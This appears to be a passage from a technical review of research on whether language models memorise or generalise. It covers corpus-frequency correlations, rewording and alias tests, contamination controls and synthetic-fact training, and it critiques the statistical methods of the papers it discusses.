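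Some studies also count how often a corpus uses a particular name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B's accuracy correlates with the frequency of the name in the question, but more strongly with the frequency of the person or thing it refers to.

### The distributional memorisation hypothesis

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a wild guess. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared corpus frequencies with the model's probabilities instead. They hypothesised that a model's probabilities rank answers in the same order as the frequencies in its corpus when it relies on memorisation for a task, and in a different order when it generalises. They expected factual questions to depend on memorisation and reasoning problems on generalisation.

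To test this, they needed a way to link a question to its answer in the corpus. An ordinary n-gram count covers only words that are next to each other, while a document may mention a novelist in its first paragraph and a birthplace in its tenth. Wang and colleagues therefore built what they call a task-gram table, which lists pairs of phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. They made it in three steps:

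1. They took every phrase of n words from each question, and every phrase from its answer, and formed all the possible pairs. For TriviaQA, where answers are short, they used the whole answer as one phrase.
2. An embedding model measured how close in meaning the two phrases in each pair were. They kept the pairs above a threshold, which for TriviaQA was a cosine similarity of 0.75 for three-word phrases and 0.65 for five-word phrases.
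3. They searched the corpus and kept the pairs that occur together in at least one document.

One TriviaQA question asks which singer had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". The table pairs "time ever saw" from that question with the answer, "Roberta Flack".

Each pair then gets a probability, where C is a count in the corpus:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(question phrase and answer phrase in one document) / C(question phrase)

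These probabilities make up the task-gram language model. The language model under test also gives each pair a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens given the question. Distributional memorisation is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities, which compares only how they rank the pairs.

Here is an example with invented numbers and four novelists:

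| Question phrase | Answer phrase | Documents with both | Count of question phrase | Corpus probability (rank) | Model's probability (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coetzee was born | Cape Town | 500 | 2,000 | 0.25 (1) | 0.60 (1) |
| Gordimer was born | Springs | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 (2) | 0.10 (3) |
| Paton was born | Pietermaritzburg | 90 | 600 | 0.15 (3) | 0.30 (2) |
| Lessing was born | Kermanshah | 60 | 1,200 | 0.05 (4) | 0.02 (4) |

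If there are m pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. With only four pairs, a correlation of 0.8 means little, because 4 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high. The TriviaQA test set that Wang and colleagues used has about 10,000 questions.

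The measure compares the probabilities of correct answers to different questions. In the example, it tests whether the model gives a higher probability to Coetzee's correct birthplace than to Gordimer's. It doesn't test whether the model gives Cape Town a higher probability than Durban when asked where Coetzee was born.

The counts are also imperfect because a document can contain both phrases without connecting them. In addition, Wang and colleagues counted shared documents with WIMBD but counted single phrases with infini-gram, which counts every occurrence. If a document repeats the question phrase, the ratio is lower than the true share of documents.

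### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Besides TriviaQA, they used MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), translations from the 2009 WMT workshop, and GSM8K (school maths problems). They first checked that the Pile shares no runs of 8 or 14 words with the tests. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the questions, but the Pile can still contain sentences that state the answers.

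| Task | Correlation with corpus frequencies | As the models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 at its strongest | Correlation rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 at its strongest | Correlation falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Generally weaker | Correlation falls |
| Translation | Not significant | Models produce more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile |
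| GSM8K | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

The paper is inconsistent about which phrase length gave the strongest correlation for TriviaQA. One paragraph gives a correlation above 0.35 for three-word phrases and below 0.25 for five-word phrases, but the next gives a value above 0.35 for five-word phrases. The first paragraph is probably right, because the paper describes the MMLU results, where three-word phrases had the strongest correlation, as similar to those for TriviaQA.

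Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlation with infinity-gram probabilities, which depend on the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus. On TriviaQA and MMLU, this correlation never exceeded the best task-gram correlation, and it fell as models got larger. Models' confidence in a fact therefore seems to depend less on the exact words before the answer than on how often the question's phrases and the answer appear in the same document.

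The TriviaQA result supports the hypothesis best, but its correlation of 0.35 is modest and leaves most of the differences in the model's confidence unexplained.

The MMLU results are harder to interpret. Pythia models score around chance on MMLU, so variation in their probabilities is weak evidence of how a model answers such questions when it knows the material. The division into knowledge and reasoning is also debatable, since it puts logical fallacies under knowledge and high-school biology under reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation falls with model size on knowledge subjects because MMLU questions cover rarer facts than TriviaQA questions, and larger models can recall those facts only by departing from the corpus frequencies. They didn't test this explanation separately.

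In translation, models were more accurate for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but their probabilities didn't correlate significantly with the frequencies of individual pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that translation doesn't come from memorisation, and suggest that models transfer skills from one language to another. The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence against memorisation, because the counts might be a poor guide to what the model learned about each phrase.

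GSM8K is the least informative of the four. The Pythia models solved less than 5% of the problems, so Wang and colleagues scored them on how closely their working resembled the correct working. They also replaced the Spearman correlation with the Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in a different order. The four novelists in the example form six pairs, and the rankings disagree on one (Gordimer and Paton), so the distance is 1/6. For both Pythia and OLMo models, the distance increased with model size, which Wang and colleagues describe as growing generalisation. But two unrelated rankings have a distance of about 0.5, so an increase towards that level could also mean that the model's probabilities were becoming less related to the counts.

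### The gradient check

A correlation can arise even if the counted documents had no effect on the model, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of individual documents. They calculated what change to the model's weights would make the answer phrase more likely in a training document, and what change would make it more likely in the test example. If the two changes are similar, training on the document should have helped with the test example. For each example, they drew 50 matching documents at random and added up the similarity over several checkpoints.

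On TriviaQA, MMLU and translation, documents that contained both phrases had more estimated influence than documents that contained only the answer. As models got larger, the average influence rose slightly on TriviaQA and fell on the other two tasks, in line with the correlations.

The comparison between model sizes is less reliable than the comparison between documents, because the score depends on the size of the changes as well as their similarity, and their typical size can differ between models. A high score also doesn't show what the model learned from the document. A sentence about Roberta Flack could help the model memorise that sentence or learn who sang the song.

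### Rewriting the instructions

Wang and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from the hypothesis. If factual questions benefit from memorisation, then instructions in familiar wording should help, and if reasoning benefits from generalisation, unfamiliar wording should help. They had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for each task repeatedly, aiming either for phrases that are common in the training data or for phrases that are rare. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each version:

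| Test and wording | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia-Instruct 6.9B | Pythia 12B | OLMo 7B | OLMo-Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, common wording | 17 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 29 |
| TriviaQA, rare wording | 9 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.8 | 10 |
| GSM8K, common wording | 2.6 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K, rare wording | 2.8 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 7.9 |

The GSM8K differences are tiny. The test has a little over 1,000 problems, so the 0.1-point gap for Pythia 12B is about one problem, and a score of 7% has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way. All five differences go in the predicted direction, but they aren't five separate confirmations because they come from only two pairs of instructions, one for each corpus.

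Most of the TriviaQA differences are too large to be chance, but the common wording may have helped for a reason other than its familiarity. TriviaQA counts an answer as correct only if it matches an accepted answer exactly. The OLMo models were told to give "a single word or concise phrase" in the common version and "a clear and specific word or brief phrase" in the rare one. A model that responds to the rare version with a full sentence gets no credit, even if the sentence contains the right answer. The experiment also changed only how familiar the instructions were, not how often the corpus states the facts.

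### Whether larger models copy more or less

Wang and colleagues' translation result seems to contradict Merrill and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models write less original text. They measured n-gram novelty by finding, for each token, the longest stretch ending there that also occurs in the Pile. This stretch averaged 4.2 tokens for the 70-million-parameter model and 6.2 for the 12-billion-parameter model.

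Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the prompts, because Merrill and colleagues prompted the models with text from the Pile's own validation set, which could have encouraged the models to repeat what they had memorised. But Merrill and colleagues used no prompt when they compared model sizes. When they prompted the largest model with 100 tokens from the Pile, the average rose only from 6.2 to 7.6.

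The more likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Merrill and colleagues looked for unbroken runs of text, while Wang and colleagues looked for an English phrase and its translation in the same document. A larger model could use more stock Spanish phrases and still match them with English phrases that don't appear with them in any document in the Pile. Wang and colleagues also reported the number of new pairs, not their share of all pairs. That number can rise simply because the translations improve, since a better translation contains more recognisable pairs of every kind. For one English sentence, they list eight pairs for the 12-billion-parameter model and five for a 410-million-parameter model, which produced a garbled translation.

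Merrill and colleagues also found that the largest model predicted the last token of an n-gram better if the n-gram was more frequent in the Pile. Besides affecting factual recall, frequency may partly determine a model's answers to a multiple-choice test, since the option label "a)" occurs about 25 million times in the Pile and "d)" about 11 million times.

### How the correlation changes with training and size

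The most detailed study of n-gram frequencies during training is Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). They tested 1,418 saved versions of language models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, on words from sentences that didn't occur in the training data. They compared the probability each model gave a word with the word's n-gram probability, for n from 1 to 5.

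Early in training, the models' probabilities mostly followed the overall frequency of each word. They then followed two-word frequencies, then three-word frequencies, and so on, while the correlation with shorter sequences declined. Small and large models ended up with similar correlations for longer sequences, but the correlation for shorter sequences fell further in large models.

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the model's probabilities from three quantities: the word's overall frequency, its five-word frequency and how close its meaning was to that of the words before it. These explained the most early in training, when they accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variation. Later they explained less, but always at least half, even in the largest models.

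These models were predicting sentences they had never seen, so following the frequencies of short phrases is a normal part of predicting language, not a sign that a model has memorised a passage. The results also hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues counted the words in a corpus the model had not trained on. Much of the correlation must therefore come from what the two corpora share, which is largely the English language.

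The correlations with facts may have the same problem. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora, so a fact that is common in the Pile is nearly always common in C4 too. Pythia's probabilities would probably follow C4 counts almost as well as Pile counts, although Pythia never trained on C4. Comparing the two correlations would show how much of the effect is specific to the training data, much as unseen passages do in tests of verbatim memorisation.

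In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used the infinity-gram version of distributional memorisation to follow five Pythia models on TriviaQA through training. The measure rose to a peak, then stayed level or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after the measure had levelled off.

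The infinity-gram model seldom uses long contexts on TriviaQA, where the longest matching context had four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. So the language models first learned the frequencies of short phrases and only later learned to answer many of the questions. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that infinity-gram probabilities are the poorer guide to factual recall. Distributional memorisation can therefore stay level while a model's factual knowledge grows, depending on which counts are used to measure it.

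Jacobs and Grobol also found that the link between a model's probabilities and the frequencies of short phrases weakens as models get larger (*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, 2026). They used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each completed by at least 100 people. The correlation between a model's probabilities and the frequencies of five-word phrases fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Over the same range, the models' predictions generally became more like people's. Jacobs and Grobol counted the phrases in Wikipedia, so the decline doesn't directly show that larger models depend less on the Pile. Correlations were also lower for models trained on the Pile without near-duplicate documents than for those trained on the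 full Pile, especially among small models.

This is consistent with the finding that larger models copy longer runs of text. A model that can use more context will rely less on the last few words, both when it reproduces a long passage and when it predicts a sensible continuation.

### Tracing errors in step-by-step reasoning

Wang and colleagues gave each task a single score, while *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the group that studied training) calculates a score for each token. It studies chain-of-thought answers, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its conclusion, because one wrong token in an early step can make everything after it wrong.

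Their method, STIM, takes the model's 20 most probable tokens at a given point and calculates the Spearman correlation between their probabilities and each of three kinds of frequency in the corpus. The local score uses how often each candidate follows the words just before it. The mid-range score uses how often each candidate occurs together with the most influential words in the answer so far, and the long-range score does the same for words in the question. Unlike Wang and colleagues' measure, STIM compares candidates for the same position, so it can test whether the model chose a token over the alternatives because of its frequency.

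In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the corpus, which suggests that the model followed a familiar word pattern instead of counting.

Li and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters on maths problems, calculations, counting and capitalising titles. They also made unusual versions of each task, for example by writing numbers in binary. A second model found the first faulty step in each wrong answer, and GPT-4o picked out the wrong tokens in that step. The local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task and version.

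The paper's abstract describes local memorisation as "leading to up to 67% of wrong tokens", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The method attributes every wrong token to whichever form of memorisation has the highest of the three scores, even when all three are low. If the scores were equally likely to be highest, each would be highest a third of the time. To show that local patterns cause errors, we would also need to know how often the local score is highest for correct tokens.

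High scores helped find errors, but not very reliably. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random.

On the ordinary tasks, correct steps had higher scores than faulty ones, while on the unusual versions, faulty steps had higher scores. Li and colleagues suggest that memorised patterns help when a problem is familiar and lead to errors when it isn't. If this plausible explanation is right, a high score alone can't show whether a model reasoned well. For example, the most frequent continuation of "2 + 2 =" is also the correct one, so a model is likely to produce it whether or not it can add.

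### What frequency cannot separate

The main weakness of the distributional memorisation hypothesis is that frequency helps a model learn facts as well as memorise text. If 500 documents state that Coetzee was born in Cape Town, the model has 500 chances to do either. Either way, it should be more confident about Coetzee than about a writer whose birthplace appears in five documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may improve with frequency because more relevant data helps a model generalise, and they introduce the correlation to tell the two apart. But the correlation is ambiguous too, because a model that generalises better from more examples will also give higher probabilities to more frequent facts.

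A count also doesn't distinguish 500 copies of one biography from 500 different articles. The copies make the model more likely to recite the text, while the different articles make it more likely to learn the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. In its summary of earlier work, *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that models in controlled experiments could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several wordings, not just one wording repeated. A more informative test would hold the number of documents constant and vary the number of wordings.

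Defining generalisation as a low correlation causes further trouble, because a correlation can be low for many reasons. Consider five imaginary models:

| How the model answers | Likely correlation with corpus frequencies | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| Recites sentences, more reliably if they have more copies | High | Memorising |
| Recalls facts it can use in any wording, more reliably if more documents state them | High | Memorising |
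| Infers answers from other facts | Depends on how common those facts are | Either |
| Gives random probabilities | Near zero | Generalising |
| Is almost certain of every correct answer | Possibly near zero, since little is left to rank | Generalising |

By this definition, a model that knows nothing and a model that knows everything could both count as generalising. A falling correlation is therefore evidence of generalisation only if there is other evidence, such as success on new problems, that the model has become more capable. There is little such evidence for Pythia on GSM8K, where it solves under 5% of the problems.

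A positive correlation is still useful. Together with the retraining experiment, it makes it unlikely that models answer trivia questions by general reasoning alone. It also helps identify the facts on which a model is likely to be unreliable, however the model stores them.

Questions whose subject and answer never appear in the same document may reveal the most about recitation, since a model could hardly answer them by reciting a document. These studies left such questions out. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs of phrases that share at least one document, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because they suspected entity-linking errors.

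## Does the answer survive a change of wording

An invariance test rewords a question without changing its meaning and checks whether the model's answer changes. A stored fact should survive any such rewording, but recitation should fail once the question stops resembling the memorised passage. The test doesn't require the training data, as a search or a count does, so researchers can also run it on closed models.

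### The same person under another name

The smallest useful change is to the name in the question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues built RedirectQA, a set of questions about 14,672 facts. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Editors label many redirects by type, so the researchers could collect 15,888 alternative names and sort them into pseudonyms, abbreviations, misspellings and so on. Each fact has one correct answer, and only the name in the question changes. These are some of the answers from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model:

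| Question | Name in the article's title | Alternative name |
|---|---|---|
| What is …'s occupation? | David Guetta: "DJ" (right) | Jack Back: "actor" (wrong) |
| What sport does … play? | José García Castro: "baseball" (wrong) | Pepillo II: "soccer" (right) |
| In what city was … born? | J. M. Coetzee: "Cape Town" (right) | J M Coetzee: "Cape Town" (right) |
| What is …'s occupation? | Stan Coveleski: "baseball player" (right) | Stan Covaleski: "actor" (wrong) |

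Jack Back is a pseudonym of the French musician David Guetta. The model could state Guetta's occupation under one name but not the other, so the fact was in its weights, but not every wording retrieved it. The model still gave Coetzee's birthplace after a change of wording, but the only change was the removal of two full stops.

In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs of names, the same model was right with one name and wrong with the other in 23.7% of cases. In most of these cases, it was right with the article's title and wrong with the alternative name. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly with the title, it got 40% wrong with the alternative name. Of the 7,383 it got wrong with the title, it got 8% right with the alternative name.

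Nishida and colleagues then ran RedirectQA on 13 models, including Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. All 13 changed some answers when the name changed. They were most consistent when only the spelling, capitals or accents differed, and least consistent with alternative names and abbreviations. Initials were especially hard, while long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain part of the usual one. Larger models tended to be more consistent, with exceptions. The results were similar when the researchers also reworded the rest of the question.

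### The frequency of a name and of its owner

If a model stored facts separately for each name, its accuracy on questions about Jack Back, an alias of David Guetta, would depend on how often the training data mentions "Jack Back", and mentions of "David Guetta" would make no difference. Nishida and colleagues tested this by counting how often each name appears in the training data and how often the person or thing is mentioned under any name.

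The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely one count tracks accuracy after removing what the other count can explain:

| Model | Name in the question | Total frequency of the person or thing | Frequency of that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Article's title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia 12B | Alternative name | 0.146 | 0.064 |
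| OLMo 2 32B | Article's title | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Alternative name | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Only the total frequency mattered for questions that used the article's title, but both mattered for questions that used alternative names. Nishida and colleagues conclude that factual memory depends partly on names but isn't tied to a single one.

This is reasonable, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.148 means that total frequency explains about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The analysis also had to exclude every name that the counting program never found in the corpus, leaving 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name. The excluded names probably include many of the rarest, which a model is least likely to have connected to their owners. Total frequency could also matter even for a model that recites. Encyclopedia entries often give a person's other names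 in the first sentence, so either name might bring out the same memorised passage.

### Replacing words with synonyms

Another kind of test keeps the names and changes the ordinary words. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) did this in *Lexical Popularity* with two OLMo models, trained on Dolma, and two Pythia models, trained on the Pile.

They first measured how common the wording of each test item is in the model's training data, using a measure called the Instance Popularity Score. They split the item into overlapping sequences of seven tokens and counted each sequence in the corpus. They then ranked the counts for the whole test and divided them into ten equal groups, so a sequence scores 1 if it is among the rarest tenth and 10 if it is among the most common. The item's score is the average:

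IPS(item) = (sum of the scores of its sequences) / (number of sequences)

If the model has to choose between two options, what matters is how much more popular the correct one is:

relative popularity = (IPS of correct option − IPS of wrong option) / IPS of correct option

For example, if the correct option scores 8 and the wrong one 6, the relative popularity is 0.25. Ruzzetti and colleagues split each test at the median and compared the halves. The models generally did better on the popular half, by up to 20% on PIQA, which asks which of two ways to do a practical task is more sensible. The difference was small on grammar tests.

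This gap is weak evidence of memorisation. People write about sensible ways of doing things more often than silly ones, so the correct option tends to have the more common wording in any large collection of English, including one the model wasn't trained on.

The synonym test is more direct, because it changes the wording of the same item. A program replaced nouns and verbs with random synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The replacements were generally rarer in the training data than the original words. Besides PIQA, the tests included LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a story passage, and COPA, where it chooses the likelier cause or effect. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the change:

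| Model | LAMBADA | PIQA | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 61.0 → 45.1 | 74.9 → 61.6 | 79 → 59 |
| OLMo 7B | 70.8 → 54.0 | 79.2 → 64.6 | 85 → 65 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.7 → 47.8 | 74.0 → 62.0 | 79 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 67.1 → 48.9 | 75.2 → 62.6 | 80 → 58 |

Ruzzetti and colleagues report that the models lost between 16.25% and 27.5% of their accuracy. In absolute terms, scores fell by 12 to 22 percentage points. On COPA, where guessing would give 50%, the larger Pythia model lost most of its advantage over chance.

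Some of the loss must come from poor replacements. In one COPA item, "The woman was arrested. She committed assault" became "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault". The LAMBADA example in the paper is worse, because the program changed the last word of the passage, which the model has to predict, from "registration" to "enrollment". A model that still predicted "registration" would have been marked down for a sensible answer. A small language model judged that about 95% of a sample of altered items kept their meaning, but it had been instructed not to penalise unusual words.

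The grammar tests suggest how much odd wording can lower accuracy by itself. The model chooses which of two sentences is grammatical, and the sentences are artificial, such as "Raymond hasn't referenced himself", so there is no fact to recall. On three of the four tests, the models still lost 12% to 16% of their accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms, not much less than the 16% to 18% they lost on PIQA.

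Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the test items. They measured how readily each model could complete an item from its first half, and they looked at other standard signs of memorisation. None of these measures predicted which items a model got right. The models therefore depend on familiar wording in some way, but probably not because they memorised the test items.

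### Rewording exam questions

Rewording a whole question comes closer to what users do. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) took 100 questions from six subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase, and the other described the main people or things instead of naming them, for example by replacing "Coetzee" with "the author of *Disgrace*". Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

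The models' results varied widely around the averages. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each lost more than 13 points on both versions, while GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, possibly because it had written them. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports a paraphrase test separately from its main results because one of the models being compared had likewise written the questions.

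But GPT-4o's gain may not be real. Nearly all the scores are possible on a test of 96 questions. The exceptions are the original scores of GPT-4o (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (52.9%), which match 10/17 and 9/17, so these two baselines may come from a different set of questions. The paper's results by subject, which should average the same answers, give an original accuracy of 66.0% and a drop of 11.5 points on the indirect versions, not 7.0.

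DeepSeek-R1 also had an odd result, scoring 29% on the original questions when guessing would give 25%. A fault in running the model or reading its answers seems the more likely cause, though Reddy and Karmakar attribute the score to an unusual form of memorisation.

Even without these problems, the sample is too small to support conclusions about individual subjects. The paper emphasises a 19.8-point drop in both law and ethics, but each subject has only about 17 questions. The paper also doesn't describe any check that the new versions were equivalent to the old ones.

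### Answers that change in both directions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used more questions and checked the rewordings. They tested 13 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of the cases they reviewed.

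On SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% across all the wordings. But for 13.9% of the questions, it was right on the original and usually wrong on the paraphrases, or the reverse. It gained about as many correct answers as it lost, so its average accuracy hardly changed.

The number of correct answers a model gains on a paraphrase matters for interpreting the number it loses. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording, and gets 50 right in the original wording. On a paraphrase, it will lose about 25 of those and gain about 25 of the others. Someone who looked only at the first 50 would conclude that half of the model's correct answers depended on memorised wording, though none did. Faghih and colleagues similarly warn that sensitivity to wording can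 look like the effect of having trained on the test.

In the preliminary test of alternative names, by contrast, Pythia lost far more answers than it gained, so chance alone can't explain that result.

Some headline figures for instability overstate how much rewording affects whether a model answers correctly. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues count a switch between a wrong answer and a refusal as a mismatch. One small model has a mismatch rate of 22% on SimpleQA but gets only about 1% of the questions right, so nearly all of its mismatches must be of this kind. Trying more wordings also makes a failure on at least one of them more likely. A model with an independent 98% chance of answering each of nine wordings correctly would still fail at least once on about 17% of questions (1 − 0.98⁹). *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write equivalent questions that another model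 will get wrong. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often ordinary rewording causes errors.

### Stronger models and the direction of the question

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and ten other models. The three named here are the strongest models that have had a detailed test of this kind. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked about each in several ways. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without that text. Two asked for the fact in the same direction as the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which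 band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). In each direction, one question stayed close to the article's wording and the other was phrased more naturally.

The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. But when they didn't write out any reasoning first, they failed to answer all four questions for a quarter to a third of the facts.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between the two kinds of wording and found no significant difference in overall performance, though gains and losses may have cancelled out. The direction of the question did make a difference. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9% and the reverse ones for 74%. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple-choice, so the models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce.

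The facts that GPT-5 could supply only when given the article's text look like recitation, but the text's roughly 100 words on the subject could also help a model find a fact it has stored in a more general form. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as better access to stored knowledge, though some of it could be recitation, since a model that reasons at length can restate the question until it resembles a passage it has memorised.

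### What a changed or unchanged answer can mean

A model can fail a reworded question even if it didn't recite its answer to the original, because the rewording may make the question harder to understand or change its meaning. Equivalent rewordings are hard to produce automatically. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) had a small model try up to three times to reword each of 200 questions, and only 138 questions got a rewording that passed strict checks. Dropping the other 62 avoids bad rewordings but leaves a sample of questions that are easy to reword.

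Using an unfamiliar name in the question tests a second fact, because the model has to know that Jack Back is David Guetta as well as what Guetta does. Nishida and colleagues asked the largest Pythia model whether pairs of names referred to the same person or thing, and it scored 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A model this weak may be bad at yes-or-no questions, but the score is also what we would expect if it had never linked many of the names. In that case, its failure on "Jack Back" is little evidence of how it stores Guetta's occupation.

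Researchers can confuse the effect of changing a name with the effect of changing its script. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which compares questions in the Latin and Devanagari scripts, reports this problem in an earlier version of its data. Some pairs used two different names for a person instead of the same name in both scripts, so either change could have caused a wrong answer. The researchers rebuilt the dataset and checked every item by hand.

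An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because it may be a default, like "Cape Town" for every South African writer. Pythia's default for unfamiliar names seems to be "actor", which it gave for both Jack Back and the misspelt Stan Covaleski. It could therefore pass the test on a real actor without having stored any facts about them.

An answer that stays the same when the question is reworded may also rest on many memorised wordings. The corpus probably states Coetzee's birthplace in hundreds of ways, and a model that had memorised many of those sentences separately could match most rewordings of the question to one of them. Such a model would be hard to tell apart from one with a single stored fact, unless the question used a wording unlike anything in the corpus or required combining the fact with another.

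### Comparing with questions the model never saw

Separating memorised wording from ordinary difficulty takes controls, as in tests of verbatim memorisation. Here the controls are questions on the same subjects, equally difficult but absent from the training data, and reworded in the same way. The effect of having seen the original wording is then

effect = (drop on seen questions) − (drop on unseen questions)

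If accuracy falls from 80% to 68% on the seen questions and from 70% to 61% on the unseen ones, the effect of having seen the question is 12 − 9 = 3 points. Rewording lowers accuracy by the other 9 points even when the model has no memorised question. Neither RedirectQA nor the synonym test included this comparison, so their results combine the two effects.

For factual questions, only the wording under test should be missing from the corpus; the fact itself must still be there. If no document gave any clue to a writer's birthplace, the model could only guess, and a wrong answer to the reworded question would not be due to the rewording. With Pythia or OLMo, a researcher could search the corpus for the fact and for the wording, including near-copies.

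Closed models make the comparison harder, because nobody outside the company knows which questions are new to them. The amount of leakage also varies between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found signs that 0.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had leaked into one recent base model and 80.1% into another. Comparing against models that predate the test doesn't work well either. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried this with 69 models, but only a handful were old enough, and those were weak. On GSM8K, the estimated effect of contamination was positive with one averaging method and negative with another.

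A researcher can instead create the difference by training a model on some questions and not others. *CleanScore* (2026) tried this in a study using the science exam ARC. Training on the exact wording of some questions should have improved accuracy on them by at least 5 points more than on the rest. Instead, accuracy on them fell by 22 points relative to the rest. Because the training didn't have its intended effect, the study could not show anything about paraphrases.

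A model's answers to seen and unseen questions can also differ without any rewording. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a Llama 2 model contaminated with some of the questions. For each leaked question, the answers stayed close to a single solution, while answers to the other questions varied widely.

If rewording lowers a model's accuracy more on questions from its training data than on matched unseen ones, the model was relying on the original wording. If accuracy falls by the same amount on both, the model may have stored the facts, or it may have memorised so many statements of them that changing one wording makes no difference. To tell which, researchers have to control how many wordings of each fact a model trains on.

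## Training models on known passages and facts

Researchers who write part of the training text know which facts it states, how often and in what words. If they also choose at random which texts to include, the texts left out are ideal controls, because the two groups differ only by chance. Search and rewording tests can't provide such controls. For example, web pages about J. M. Coetzee differ from pages about a minor novelist in many ways besides their number.

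Invented facts also rule out some other ways a model could get an answer right. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses biographies of imaginary people, points out that no fact in such a dataset follows from any other, so the model can't have inferred a correct answer. If researchers draw each fact at random from a list, they also know how often a guess would be right.

### One biography or five

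Much of this work goes back to Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. There were 200 possible cities, so a random guess at someone's birth city would be right about once in 200 times.

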